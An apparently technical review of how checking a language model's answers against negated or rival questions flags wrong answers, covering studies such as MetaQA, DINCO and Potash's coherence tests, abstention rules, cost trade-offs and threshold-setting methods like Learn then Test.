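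A chart whose data points are models instead of questions can't show whether the flag marks errors in single answers. Li and colleagues, for example, compared two systems and found that Jev was both more coherent and more accurate than Qwen's next-token readout. The label Jev rated most likely was correct on 63.8% of items, compared with 56.3% for Qwen's readout.

Three hypothetical models get 5%, 15% and 25% of claims wrong and fail the check on the same percentages of pairs. Within each model, the failures are unrelated to errors in the original answers. Error rate and failure rate are perfectly correlated across the models, yet the flag doesn't help find errors in any of them. Pooling 1,000 questions from each model makes the flag look useful, with 19% of flagged answers wrong compared with 14% of the rest. This difference arises only because the worst model contributes the most flags.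 Pooling easy and hard topics can have the same effect, so results should appear separately for each model and, where there are enough questions, each topic.

It is easy to spot a report that gives a higher accuracy but leaves out coverage, so that readers can't tell how many answers were withheld. A system can reach almost any accuracy by answering only the easiest questions. Even with the modest gain in the example, the system gives 784 right answers instead of 850. Some reports combine accuracy at all levels of coverage into one number, the area under the risk-coverage curve. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) criticises this number for giving too much weight to errors made with high confidence.

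Choosing a cutoff on the test data makes a flag look better than it is. This problem affects a cutoff for the complement deviation but not the yes/no check, whose cutoff is fixed at 0.5. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in medicine in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*. They drew 1,000 simulated studies of each size from the records of 44,503 people, about 10% of whom had major depression, and picked the cutoff that performed best in each study. In studies of 100 people, this overstated recall by 6.4 percentage points on average, and the chosen cutoffs ranged from 2 to 21 on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. With 1,000 people, the overstatement was still 1.8 points. A cutoff fixed in advance produced almost no overstatement.

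An oddly exact cutoff, such as 0.137, and no mention of a second set of questions suggest that the cutoff was tuned on the test questions. *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) chooses the cutoff on one set and applies it unchanged to another, which is safer. Trying several wordings or readouts on the test questions and reporting the best one also makes the flag look better than it is, even if the cutoff never changes.

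The flag's precision can depend entirely on the mix of true and false claims in the test. When a model affirms both a claim and its negation, its original answer is wrong exactly when the claim is false. So if a model affirms both on a random 10% of questions and answers the rest correctly, the flag's precision is the share of claims that are false, about 80% in one test and 20% in another if those are the shares. If the model instead rejects both, the precision is the share of claims that are true. A report should therefore give the number of true and false claims and a separate table for each, so that readers can reweight the counts to match the mix they expect in use.

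## How often a failed check has marked a wrong answer

As of December 2026, no published study seems to compare a model's errors, question by question, with its contradictions between claims and their negations, so the negation check on its own has no measured precision or recall. The available evidence, from similar checks on single answers and comparisons between whole models, gives some idea of what a direct test would find.

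### Data that come close to a direct test

At least two groups have most of the data for such a test. Li and colleagues have the correct label for each of their 480 pairs, and Paleka and colleagues released their forecasts with the questions' outcomes. Both groups report errors and contradictions separately.

Imel and Qin come a little closer to measuring this, because they split their results by whether the claim was true. They asked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, for the probability of each of 48 real claims and of its negation. Fact-checkers had assessed the claims, and half were true and half false. The prompts were unusual because they simulated a discussion, giving the model an earlier probability of its own and the probabilities of four peers. Imel and Qin flipped all of these for the negated claim. The absolute deviation averaged 0.33. The signed deviation averaged +0.35 for the true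 claims and +0.02 for the false ones.

These averages show which of the two answers was further off. The signed errors on a claim and its negation sum to the deviation. If the claim is true, its probability can only be too low and the negation's can only be too high, so a deviation of +0.35 means the error on the negation was larger by 0.35, as with probabilities of 0.80 for a true claim and 0.55 for its negation. For the false claims, the error on the claim was larger, but only by 0.02. Over all 48 claims, the answers to the negations were further from the truth than the answers to the claims by about 0.16 on average. So in this test a deviation was probably a better sign of a problem with the answer to the negation than of a wrong original answer. The averages don't give the number of deviating pairs in which the original answer was wrong.

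In a separate simulation, the gap between the wordings was even larger. Imel and Qin described six situations with two possible outcomes each, such as a token that is either red or blue, and gave the model a record that stated the outcome. They then fed the answers into the next round's prompts. After five rounds, Llama 3.2 3B had a Brier score of 0.07 with one wording and 0.35 with the complementary one. Averaging the two answers made them consistent, but the average was less accurate than the better wording alone.

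Fluri and colleagues read the answers behind GPT-3.5-turbo's most extreme failures on negated forecasts, which a check would flag first. In many of them, the model had overlooked "not" or otherwise misread the question as asking about the opposite event. In others, it had understood the negated question but still reported the probability of the original event. None of these failures is evidence of whether the original forecast was right. GPT-4 handled the negations correctly on the same questions, so the finding may not hold for newer models, though some of them still have trouble with negation in other tests.

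### Methods that include a negated question

MetaQA, the error detector by Yang and colleagues, is the best-known method that uses negations and has results for single answers. It works in four steps:

1. The model answers a question with a short, complete sentence.
2. The same model writes several sentences that mean the same as its answer and several that negate it.
3. In separate calls, the model judges whether each of these sentences is true, with the options yes, no and not sure.
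4. Each verdict gets a score. A "no" to a paraphrase or a "yes" to a negation scores 1, the opposite verdicts score 0, and "not sure" scores 0.5. If the average is at least 0.5, MetaQA flags the answer.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on 1,582 questions from three datasets. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, HotpotQA has questions that require combining several facts, and FreshQA includes questions about changing facts and questions with false premises. They corrected the answer key for 238 of the 817 TruthfulQA questions. For GPT-4o, precision averaged 0.70 and recall 0.50 across the three datasets. SelfCheckGPT, which repeats the same question and checks the answers for disagreement, had a precision of 0.63 and a recall of 0.31.

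Precision means little without the model's overall error rate, so the table shows both. The last column follows from the other three.

| Model and questions | Wrong answers overall | Precision | Recall | Wrong answers among those not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, TruthfulQA | 18% | 74% | 46% | 11% |
| GPT-4o, HotpotQA | 28% | 76% | 58% | 15% |
| GPT-4o, FreshQA | 17% | 60% | 47% | 10% |
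| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 55% | 71% | 73% | 34% |

On TruthfulQA, a flagged GPT-4o answer was about four times as likely to be wrong as an average GPT-4o answer. Precision looks similar for GPT-3.5 on HotpotQA, but a flagged answer there was only 1.3 times as likely to be wrong as an average one, and MetaQA flagged about 37% of the right answers.

MetaQA's advantage over SelfCheckGPT may partly reflect the temperature setting. Yang and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that SelfCheckGPT worked best at 0.5, but they report setting all models to 0.1 in all experiments. At 0.1, a model's repeated answers are nearly identical, so SelfCheckGPT, which relies on disagreement between them, has little to detect. MetaQA did use fewer tokens with GPT-4o, about 15 times as many as a single answer, compared with 18 times for SelfCheckGPT.

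The main limitation for the negation check is that Yang and colleagues never report results for negations alone. They vary the number of variants MetaQA uses but not the kind. The 70% precision is therefore for paraphrases and negations combined. The paraphrases could account for nearly all of it, and the negations might even lower it.

The scoring rule suggests that the paraphrases matter a great deal. Suppose there are as many paraphrases as negations. Let s be the average score of the paraphrases and m the average score of the negations. MetaQA flags an answer when (s + m)/2 ≥ 0.5, or s + m ≥ 1. If the model affirms all the paraphrases, s is 0, and MetaQA flags the answer only if the model also affirms every negation. A single "no" to a negation then prevents the flag, even if the model contradicts itself on all the other negations.

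Many of the answers that MetaQA flags may involve no contradiction between a claim and its negation. In one published example, a model wrote that humans typically use about 10% of their brains, then judged four paraphrases of that sentence false and most of the negations true. Those verdicts are correct and consistent with each other, but they contradict the model's original sentence. Someone who asked only the two yes/no questions would get consistent answers, and would find the error only by comparing them with the original answer. When checking an answer to an open question, it therefore helps to count the original answer as a yes to the claim.

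The answer a model is most likely to write is often not the one it rates most likely to be correct. Wang and Stengel-Eskin had Qwen3-8B produce ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions, and these two answers were the same for only 592 of the questions.

The same example from MetaQA contains a faulty negation, "90% of their brains are typically unused by humans", which restates the myth. The model correctly judged it false, but the scoring rule counted that verdict as support for the original answer. The total score was still 0.75 because the other variants outweighed it. A check with only one negated question would have no other variants to offset such an error.

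*Maieutic Prompting* (Jung et al., 2022), an earlier method with the same limitation, has a model generate explanations for and against a true/false statement, then asks the model about each explanation and its negation. It keeps only the explanations for which the two answers are consistent, and looks for the verdict that agrees best with them. Accuracy on commonsense questions was up to 20% better than with earlier prompting methods. That gain doesn't show how often the discarded explanations were wrong, because it came from the whole procedure, including the search for the best overall fit, and from using the consistent explanations as evidence for a different claim.

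### Rival answers instead of a negation

Wang and Stengel-Eskin also ran the closest test to a direct one, but they compared an answer with rival answers instead of its negation. If a model hasn't learned somebody's birth year, it may assign 1980 and 1990 a probability of 0.6 each. At most one of these years can be right, so the probabilities contradict each other because they sum to more than 1.

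For the same 1,000 trivia questions, they asked Qwen3-8B separately whether each of the ten candidate answers was correct and added up the probabilities of "yes", giving less weight to candidates that meant the same thing or didn't conflict with the main answer. Three patterns were plausible in advance. If the model tends to accept suggestions on topics it knows little about, the total should be higher when its main answer is wrong. If it tends to reject every candidate on those topics, the total should be lower. If it is as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, the total should differ little.

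The mean and median totals were both higher for wrong answers than for right ones, which supports the idea that incoherence marks errors in single answers. But the two groups overlapped a lot. Some wrong answers had totals near 0, and a substantial share of right answers had totals above 1, so flagging every total above 1 would wrongly flag many right answers.

The main experiments show how much the rival answers add to the model's confidence in its own answer as a way of telling right answers from wrong ones. When the probabilities of the main answer and its rivals added up to more than 1, the main answer's probability was divided by that total. The table gives the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones, with repeated sampling as a comparison. The second and third methods each had a budget of about ten calls.

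| Model and questions | Probability of yes alone | Divided by the total | Repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.817 | 0.853 | 0.785 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, TriviaQA | 0.720 | 0.806 | 0.780 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, TriviaQA | 0.826 | 0.845 | 0.808 |
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 0.702 | 0.791 | 0.713 |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 0.644 | 0.729 | 0.750 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA | 0.617 | 0.662 | 0.748 |

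Taking the rivals into account helped every model, by 0.02 to 0.09. It worked better than repetition for the four small models on trivia, but not for the two larger models on SimpleQA, a harder set of factual questions.

A negated question could do better or worse than this. It covers every possible rival at once, including those the model didn't generate, and it takes one extra call. But the rival questions contain no "not", so they avoid false alarms from mishandled negation. The gains in the table also come from asking several extra questions per answer, and a single question would probably give a noisier signal.

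### A different rule of probability

The most recent evidence on single answers concerns a different rule, the law of total probability. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested it on seven current models. In one of his items, the question is whether a textile plant will close, and one report about it comes from a newspaper that may be careful or careless. The probability of closure then has to satisfy

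P(close) = P(careful) × P(close, if careful) + P(careless) × P(close, if careless).

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.3 to the newspaper being careful, and a probability of closure of 0.1 if it is careful and 0.4 if it is careless. Its overall probability of closure should then be 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.31. If it gives 0.45 when prompted for that probability directly in a separate call, its answers are inconsistent. Potash measures this gap as a difference in log odds, which is 0.60 here. Near a probability of 0.5, a log-odds gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

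Potash generated the items from known probabilities, so he could compare each gap with the error of the direct answer. The table covers 130 comparisons per model. Errors are in log odds, and the last column shows how much of a model's total error came from answers with gaps above 0.5.

| Model | Rank correlation of gap and error | Mean error, gap up to 0.1 | Mean error, gap above 0.5 | Answers with a gap above 0.5 | Their share of the total error |
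|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 2 | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.65 | 4 | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 16 | 25% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 1.15 | 20 | 38% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.49 | 0.41 | 1.68 | 25 | 44% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 26 | 41% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 32 | 44% |

Within every model, answers with larger gaps tended to be less accurate. Those with gaps above 0.5 had two to five times the error of those with gaps up to 0.1. But the two most coherent models had so few gaps above 0.5 that flagging them would have missed nearly all of the error.

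Part of the correlation is mechanical, as Potash points out. The gap is the difference between two estimates of the same quantity, so it can't exceed the sum of their errors. A large gap therefore guarantees that at least one estimate is far off, just as a large complement deviation does for a claim and its negation. Even if the two errors were unrelated, the gap would correlate with the error of the direct answer, because that error is part of the gap. For independent, normally distributed errors of equal size, the rank correlation would be about 0.37, compared with measured values of 0.40 to 0.62. A mechanical link is still useful to someone looking for errors, but a correlation of 0.40 is weak evidence of anything beyond that link.

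Differences between easy and hard items could explain some of the rest. In some items Potash stated every probability, and in others he used phrases such as "usually". Averaged over the models, the error of the direct answer was 0.09 on the first kind and 0.69 on the second, and most models also had larger gaps on the second kind. The correlations pool both kinds of item. A flag based on the gap may therefore partly reflect vague wording, which the user can see without extra questions. Some of the error on the vague items also can't be attributed to the model, because "usually" has no exact value.

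When the two estimates conflicted, which one was less accurate depended on the model. Among Gemini 3.8 Flash's answers with gaps above 0.5, the value calculated from the parts was closer to the truth than the direct answer 64% of the time. For Claude Haiku 5.5, it was closer only 28% of the time. A flag on the direct answer is therefore more useful for Gemini 3.8 Flash than for Claude Haiku 5.5. Similarly, when a claim is checked against its negation, the flag's precision probably depends on which of the two questions the model answers worse.

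One of Potash's simpler checks was whether the probabilities of an event and its negation sum to 1. They nearly always did. The median deviation was at most 0.02 for every model, although this figure also covers sums over longer lists of possibilities. The direct answers were still inaccurate, with average errors ranging from 0.34 to 0.73 in log odds, or roughly 8 to 17 percentage points near a probability of 0.5. On items like these, where the model reads all the evidence in the prompt, the negation check would probably flag few answers and miss most of the error. Potash doesn't compare the sums with the errors, so we don't know how often a flagged answer was wrong.

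The correlations of 0.40 to 0.62 are thus only indirect evidence for the negation check. They show that one kind of incoherence correlates with error in current models. That kind is harder to avoid than giving a statement and its negation probabilities that don't add up to 1, because the model has to reason through an unstated possibility several times and arrive at compatible numbers.

### Comparisons between forecasting systems

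Paleka and colleagues asked whether more consistent forecasting systems are also more accurate. They tested eight language models from 2024, most of them with and without step-by-step reasoning, and left out any system that did worse than answering 50% every time. For each system, they calculated an average Brier score and an average violation of each of ten consistency rules, then correlated the two across systems.

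They measured violations in two ways. The first is the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts in a certain kind of market. For probabilities p and n, it is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − n)) + √((1 − p)n)).

The second measures how many standard deviations the forecasts lie from those of a consistent forecaster with sampling noise. The table shows four rows of the results. A positive number means systems with more violations had worse Brier scores.

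| Rule | Platform questions, betting profit | Platform questions, noise measure | News questions, betting profit | News questions, noise measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.36 | −0.13 |
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

Consistency under the negation rule correlated positively with accuracy on 242 questions from the platforms Metaculus and Manifold, but negatively on 1,000 questions that a language model had written from news articles. Paleka and colleagues summarise their study as finding a positive correlation between consistency and accuracy, which is true of the combined score but not of the negation rule on news questions.

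The change of sign may be due to chance, since there were few systems. It may also arise because the betting measure penalises bold forecasts more heavily for the same deviation. Probabilities of 0.50 and 0.55 deviate by 0.05, as do probabilities of 0.97 and 0.08, but the guaranteed profit is 0.0025 for the first pair and 0.0127, about five times as much, for the second. If bold forecasts are mostly right on a set of questions, a bold system can have both more violations and a better Brier score than a cautious one.

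Even the positive correlations may mostly reflect how good the models are in general. Paleka and colleagues also compared the Brier scores with each model's error rate on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge that doesn't involve negated forecasts. The error rate correlated with the Brier scores at 0.55 on the platform questions, almost as strongly as the negation rule did, and at 0.38 on the news questions, where the negation rule's correlation was negative. The correlation that Andrews and Sarkar found between coherence and accuracy across 15 models may have the same explanation.

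None of these correlations justifies flagging a particular answer, because they use only the two averages for each system. The correlation across systems could be the same even if a system's inconsistent forecasts were its most accurate ones.

Paleka and colleagues counted a pair of forecasts as a failure if it was at least as inconsistent as giving a question and its negation probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6. By this standard, o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, failed on 58% of the platform pairs and 52% of the news pairs. Because the check flagged more than half of the pairs, it can't do much to narrow down which forecasts are wrong.

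Paleka and colleagues also tried to repair the forecasts. They replaced GPT-4o-mini's probabilities for a question and its negation with the nearest consistent pair under the betting measure. Repeating this with further negations reduced the violations but didn't reliably improve accuracy. If most deviations had come from errors in the original forecast, the adjustment would usually have moved that forecast in the right direction, and accuracy should have improved somewhat. This is weak evidence against treating a contradiction as a sign of error, because the adjustments were often small and the experiments were preliminary.

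### Wrong answers that passed

Every method with results for single answers missed a large share of the errors. The table gives the figures, none of which is for the negation check alone.

| Study and method | Model | Share of the errors that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, paraphrases and negations | GPT-4o | 50% |
| Yang and colleagues, paraphrases and negations | GPT-3.5 | 31% |
| Yang and colleagues, repeated sampling | GPT-4o | 69% |
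| Potash, law of total probability, gap up to 0.5 | seven models | 56% to 97% of the total error |

The figures for GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 are averages over the three datasets. GPT-3.5's lower miss rate came with more false alarms, so it doesn't mean that MetaQA worked better on the weaker model. Potash's figures depend on the cutoff of 0.5, and a lower cutoff would miss fewer errors but flag more answers.

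A much larger test supports the same conclusion. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) compared models' answers across altered versions of the same question, including questions from the Chartered Financial Analyst exams. Of 23,170 results, 2,014 were wrong, and 1,213 of those errors (60%) were in the high-consistency group. In 78% of these consistent errors, the model gave the identical wrong answer to all three altered versions. These identical errors make up almost half of all the errors, and a majority vote among the versions can't correct any of them.

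These figures are for altered questions in general, so they don't give a miss rate for negations. A negated question might expose some errors that rewording doesn't. For example, a model that tends to answer yes will repeat a wrong yes for every paraphrase, but it will contradict that answer by also saying yes to the negated question.

Comparing answers from several different models can also miss the errors that remain. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, this comparison did not detect the consistent errors, because the models' failures weren't independent.

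## How to use the check to withhold yes/no answers

A system can ask the model a question and its negation, answer if the two replies are consistent, and withhold its answer if they aren't. It doesn't need to know the right answer to do this. Allen and colleagues tested this rule with their verify-and-refute prompts.

### The rule

| Can the model verify it? | Can the model refute it? | What the system does |
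|---|---|---|
| yes | no | answers yes |
| no | yes | answers no |
| yes | yes | withholds: conflict |
| no | no | withholds: no knowledge |

After a conflict, the user can ask the control questions, such as a paraphrase or a list of the other possibilities, or have a person read the model's reasons for both replies. After a double no, missing information is the more likely cause. Allen and colleagues suggest retrieving relevant documents, adding them to both prompts and asking again.

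The label "no knowledge" fits only the verify-and-refute prompts. When the system asks about a claim and its negation, two no answers contradict each other, just as two yes answers do, and may come from the model's tendency to answer no. The system should still withhold its answer, but it shouldn't tell the user that the model lacks the knowledge.

Even with verify-and-refute prompts, a question can be too vague for a yes or no answer. GPT-4o could neither verify nor refute the claim that aspirin is safe for the heart. More documents wouldn't settle it, because low-dose aspirin protects the heart in some groups of patients and causes bleeding in others. To get a plain yes or no, the claim has to name the dose and the patients.

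### When withholding pays

Let E be the cost of a wrong answer and W the cost of giving none, for instance the cost of having a person look it up. If an answer has a probability r of being right, giving it has an expected cost of (1 − r)E. Withholding is therefore cheaper when

r < 1 − W/E.

If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as a missing one, the system should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) proves that no other rule based on the model's confidence has a lower expected loss, as long as that confidence matches how often the model is right.

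The same comparison works for groups of answers. In the invented test with 1,000 questions, the check flagged 120 answers, of which 54 were wrong, and passed 880, of which 96 were wrong. The table shows the total penalty for three policies, counting each withheld answer as 1.

| Cost of an error | Answer everything | Withhold the flagged answers | Withhold everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 300 | 312 | 1,000 |
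| 5 | 750 | 600 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 3,000 | 2,040 | 1,000 |

Withholding the flagged answers is worthwhile when an error is more than 120/54, or about 2.2, times as bad as a missing answer. Above 880/96, or about 9.2 times, the answers that passed aren't reliable enough either, and it would be better to hand every question to a person. Withholding only the flagged answers is the best of the three policies between those two values. The cost of the second model call narrows this range slightly.

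A wrong yes and a wrong no often do different amounts of harm. For "Is it safe to take this drug with alcohol?", a wrong yes is far worse. In such cases, the user can do the calculation separately for yes and no answers, and perhaps withhold only some of the yes answers.

### How the rule performed

Allen and colleagues used 400 questions from GPQA and 400 from SimpleQA, each paired with a proposed answer. Half of the proposed answers in each set were right. The wrong answers for GPQA came from its multiple-choice options, and those for SimpleQA came from GPT-4o Mini. In May 2025 they tested three larger models (Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and three smaller ones (Llama 4 Scout, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku). They tested each model with direct prompts, prompts for step-by-step reasoning, and prompts that added worked examples. They took the majority of three samples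 as each reply. For comparison, the same models judged each proposed answer true or false in a single prompt and never withheld a verdict.

The study measures success by macro-F1. For the verdict "true", F1 is 2h/(2h + f + m), where h is the number of true items the model called true, f the number of false items it called true, and m the number of true items it called false. Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the matching score for "false". On a balanced set, it equals accuracy when the errors fall equally on both sides and is lower than accuracy when they don't. A model that calls every item in such a set false has an accuracy of 0.50 and a macro-F1 of 0.33.

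| Questions | Models | Macro-F1, single prompt, all items | Macro-F1, verify and refute, answered items | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | larger | 0.633 | 0.699 | 58.9% |
| GPQA | smaller | 0.559 | 0.608 | 50.4% |
| SimpleQA | larger | 0.657 | 0.736 | 58.4% |
| SimpleQA | smaller | 0.570 | 0.624 | 49.9% |

For the larger models, the two prompts together used about twice as many tokens as the single prompt and took nearly three times as long.

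The results varied widely around the averages. The score rose in 31 of the 36 combinations of model, question set and prompt style. The biggest gain on SimpleQA was from 0.632 to 0.833, for GPT-4o with worked examples. Four of the five exceptions involved GPT-4o Mini, whose score fell from 0.538 to 0.428 on GPQA with worked examples. Some of that drop may come from the metric, because 94% of the verdicts the model didn't withhold were "false".

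Choosing a better prompt sometimes helped more than withholding answers. On SimpleQA, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.705 with the direct single prompt, which covered every item and used about 450 tokens. With worked examples, the verify-and-refute pair scored 0.654 on 65% of the items and used about 6,700 tokens.

The prompts probably caused some of the conflicts. The step-by-step refutation prompt instructs the model to focus on "building an affirmative case for why the answer is incorrect", while the verification prompt instructs it not to look for faults. A model that follows both instructions will tend to say yes both times. Neutral wording in both prompts should reduce these conflicts.

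Allen and colleagues also compare model families, using the step-by-step prompts on SimpleQA. They describe the GPT models as prone to contradiction and the Claude models as more cautious. The same prompts on GPQA give a different picture:

| Family (average of two models) | SimpleQA: conflict | SimpleQA: no knowledge | GPQA: conflict | GPQA: no knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 59% | 0% | 53% | 1% |
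| Llama | 53% | 3% | 45% | 1% |
| Claude | 20% | 30% | 48% | 4% |

The Claude models' caution mostly disappears on science questions, and it also depends on the prompt. On SimpleQA, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 5% conflicts and 45% double noes with direct prompts, but 28% conflicts and 7% double noes with worked examples. A system that sends conflicts to a person and double noes to a document search would therefore route many of the same questions differently if the prompt changed.

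The study's medication example shows how a clear "no" can expose a mistake in a database, but it doesn't test whether withholding answers works. A program derived 712 statements from 28 rules about classes of drugs and 200 facts about single drugs, and GPT-4o tried to verify and refute each one. Its verdicts clashed with deliberately wrong rules in 92 cases, including every statement that one of 25 opioids isn't addictive.

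### What the withheld answers were worth

The published averages allow a rough estimate of how good the withheld verdicts would have been. Treat macro-F1 as if it were accuracy, and assume that the single prompt and the pair of prompts give the same verdict wherever the pair gives one. For the larger models on GPQA, the single prompt's score x on the withheld items then satisfies

0.633 = 0.589 × 0.699 + 0.411x,

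which gives x = 0.54. On SimpleQA the result is 0.55, and for the smaller models it is 0.51 and 0.52. Guessing would score about 0.50, so withholding these verdicts lost very little.

Both assumptions are doubtful. Macro-F1 can differ from accuracy, as GPT-4o Mini's one-sided verdicts show. Asking two questions may also have improved the verdicts themselves, in addition to removing bad ones. If the single prompt scored only 0.67 on the items that weren't withheld, its score on the withheld items would be 0.58.

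Even if the assumptions hold, the rule was only somewhat better than withholding verdicts at random. On GPQA, the larger models withheld 41% of their verdicts and avoided about 52% of the errors, whereas withholding 41% at random would have avoided 41%. About 30% of the remaining verdicts were still wrong. By the calculation above, withholding by this rule is worthwhile when an error is more than about 2.2 times as bad as a missing answer. Beyond 3.3 times, it is better not to use the model at all.

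Withholding answers below a confidence threshold might work better for less money, but Allen and colleagues don't compare their rule with a threshold at equal coverage. Their only baseline answers every question. They argue that confidence scores are a poor basis for withholding because language models' scores are badly calibrated, but a threshold needs only the order of the scores. Suppose a model assigns 0.99 to answers that are right 80% of the time and 0.90 to answers that are right 60% of the time. Its scores are badly calibrated but still rank the more reliable answers higher.

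Brom and Weigang show that a single confidence score can catch most errors on an easier task. Jev, the closed model that returns probabilities, chose what a user wanted from five options and made 53 errors on 1,000 requests in Portuguese. Withholding the 10% of answers with the lowest confidence removed 32 of the 53 errors. The tasks and models are too different for a direct comparison with the verify-and-refute rule, but a second question should outperform a threshold like this one before anyone adopts it.

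### Combining the two answers

Instead of withholding an answer when the two replies disagree, a system can merge the probabilities. The simplest way is to average the claim's probability with the one implied by the negation:

m = (p + 1 − n)/2.

For p = 0.7 and n = 0.6, m is 0.55. The error in m is the average size of the errors in p and n, so on a single question, averaging moves the claim's probability closer to the truth only when the model answered the negated question more accurately than the original.

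Over many questions, averaging also brings the reduction of d²/4 that Imel and Qin derived. If B is the Brier score on the claims, B′ the score on the negations and D the average squared deviation, then

Brier score of m = (B + B′)/2 − D/4.

Averaging beats the original answers only if B′ exceeds B by less than D/2.

The forecasts collected by Yuan and colleagues narrowly fail this condition. They gave GPT-5.1 web search and 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events. The model's Brier score was 0.1517 on the original questions and 0.1765 on their complements, and the average squared deviation was 0.0468. The formula gives 0.1524 for the averaged forecasts, slightly worse than the originals alone. A weighted average with about three quarters of the weight on the original would have scored 0.1491, which is 1.7% better than the originals alone, but choosing that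 weight requires knowing the outcomes.

Yuan and colleagues tested more elaborate repairs. For each question, they also wrote lists of alternatives and chains of events in which each event implies the next, forming groups of about seven questions.

| Method | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Smallest changes that make the whole group consistent | −2.8% |
| Average of ten runs of the original question | −6.6% |
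| Trained reconciler | −9.3% |
| Trained reconciler, without the forecaster's reasoning | −2.7% |
| Trained reconciler, with ten runs of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% |
| Trained reconciler, with no penalty for inconsistency in training | −9.7% |

For a claim and its negation alone, the smallest consistent change is the plain average, which wouldn't have helped, so most of the 2.8% probably comes from the other related questions.

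Repeating the question and averaging the answers improved this forecaster's score more than forcing consistency did. If the runs vary at random around a stable value, the gain from averaging k of them is proportional to 1 − 1/k, so two runs would have improved the score by about 3.6%. A second call was therefore more useful for repeating the original question than for asking its negation. This may not hold in other setups, because each run here did its own web search, which was a source of variation, and a model that returns the same number every time gains nothing from repetition.

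The reconciler, a small language model trained to revise the forecasts, has the best score, but its lead over ten plain runs could be chance (p = 0.21). The last three rows suggest that its gain in accuracy came mostly from the forecaster's written reasoning. Removing that reasoning eliminated most of the gain, while replacing the related questions with repeats, or dropping the training penalty for inconsistency, made no significant difference to accuracy.

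A third approach is Wang and Stengel-Eskin's DINCO, which combines rival answers with repeated sampling. It divides an answer's probability by the total for the answer and its rivals if that total exceeds 1. This assumes that a model's suggestibility inflates all of these probabilities by the same factor. The gap between confidence and the actual share of right answers was smaller for DINCO than for the best competing method, by an average of 0.077 on TriviaQA and 0.092 on SimpleQA.

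Dividing also spreads out scores that cluster near the top. Qwen3-8B gave so many of its TriviaQA answers a confidence near 1 that any threshold low enough to accept a useful number of right answers also accepted 24% of the wrong ones. DINCO could rank the answers within that cluster.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin didn't use a negation as the rival, but the same calculation is possible with n in place of the rivals' total:

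| p | n | Average | Divided by the sum | Divided only if the sum exceeds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The last column follows DINCO, which does not correct low totals because a list of rivals may not include the true answer. Either a claim or its negation must be true, so here it makes sense to correct low totals as well. The other two methods always give the same verdict, which is yes whenever p is larger than n, but they assign it different levels of confidence.

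The second row is typical of a model that only partly accounts for "not". The yes/no rule would withhold this answer, while combining the two probabilities would still give a yes with moderate confidence. When p and n are nearly equal, the combined probability is close to 0.5, so the system has little basis for answering.

### Setting a threshold that keeps a promise

Suppose an operator promises that 95% of the answers the system gives will be right. The system's confidence is m in a yes and 1 − m in a no, and it answers only when that confidence is above a threshold. The obvious way to set the threshold is to test several values on questions with known answers and pick the lowest one at which at least 95% of the answers given are right.

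The promise usually doesn't hold with this method. Brom and Weigang tested it in 190 evaluations with Jev and versions of Laya, an open-weight model that also returns probabilities over listed options. In each evaluation, they drew thousands of samples from a set of questions, chose a threshold on each sample, and checked the accuracy of the resulting answers on the whole set. They counted the method as failing if accuracy fell short of the target in clearly more than 5% of the samples, which happened in 147 of the 190 evaluations. The method fails so often because it chooses a threshold where the measured accuracy only just reaches the target, and the true accuracy there is about as likely to be below the target as above it.

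A safer procedure, Learn then Test, starts at the highest threshold and works down. At each step it asks how likely so few errors would be if the true accuracy were only 95%. It continues while that chance is at most 5% and keeps the last threshold that passed. Here is an invented example with 500 labelled questions:

| Threshold | Answered | Wrong | Share right | Chance of so few errors at 95% accuracy |
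|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 150 | 1 | 99.3% | 0.4% |
| 0.90 | 220 | 4 | 98.2% | 1.3% |
| 0.80 | 300 | 10 | 96.7% | 11% |
| 0.70 | 360 | 18 | 95.0% | 56% |
| 0.60 | 420 | 30 | 92.9% | not needed |

The obvious method picks 0.70 and answers 72% of the questions. Learn then Test picks 0.90 and answers 44%. It kept the promise in all 190 evaluations by Brom and Weigang, but with fewer answers:

| Model | Evaluations | Promise kept, obvious method | Answers per 1,000, obvious method | Answers per 1,000, Learn then Test |
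|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 18 | 5 | 659 | 478 |
| Laya with extra training | 90 | 32 | 737 | 652 |
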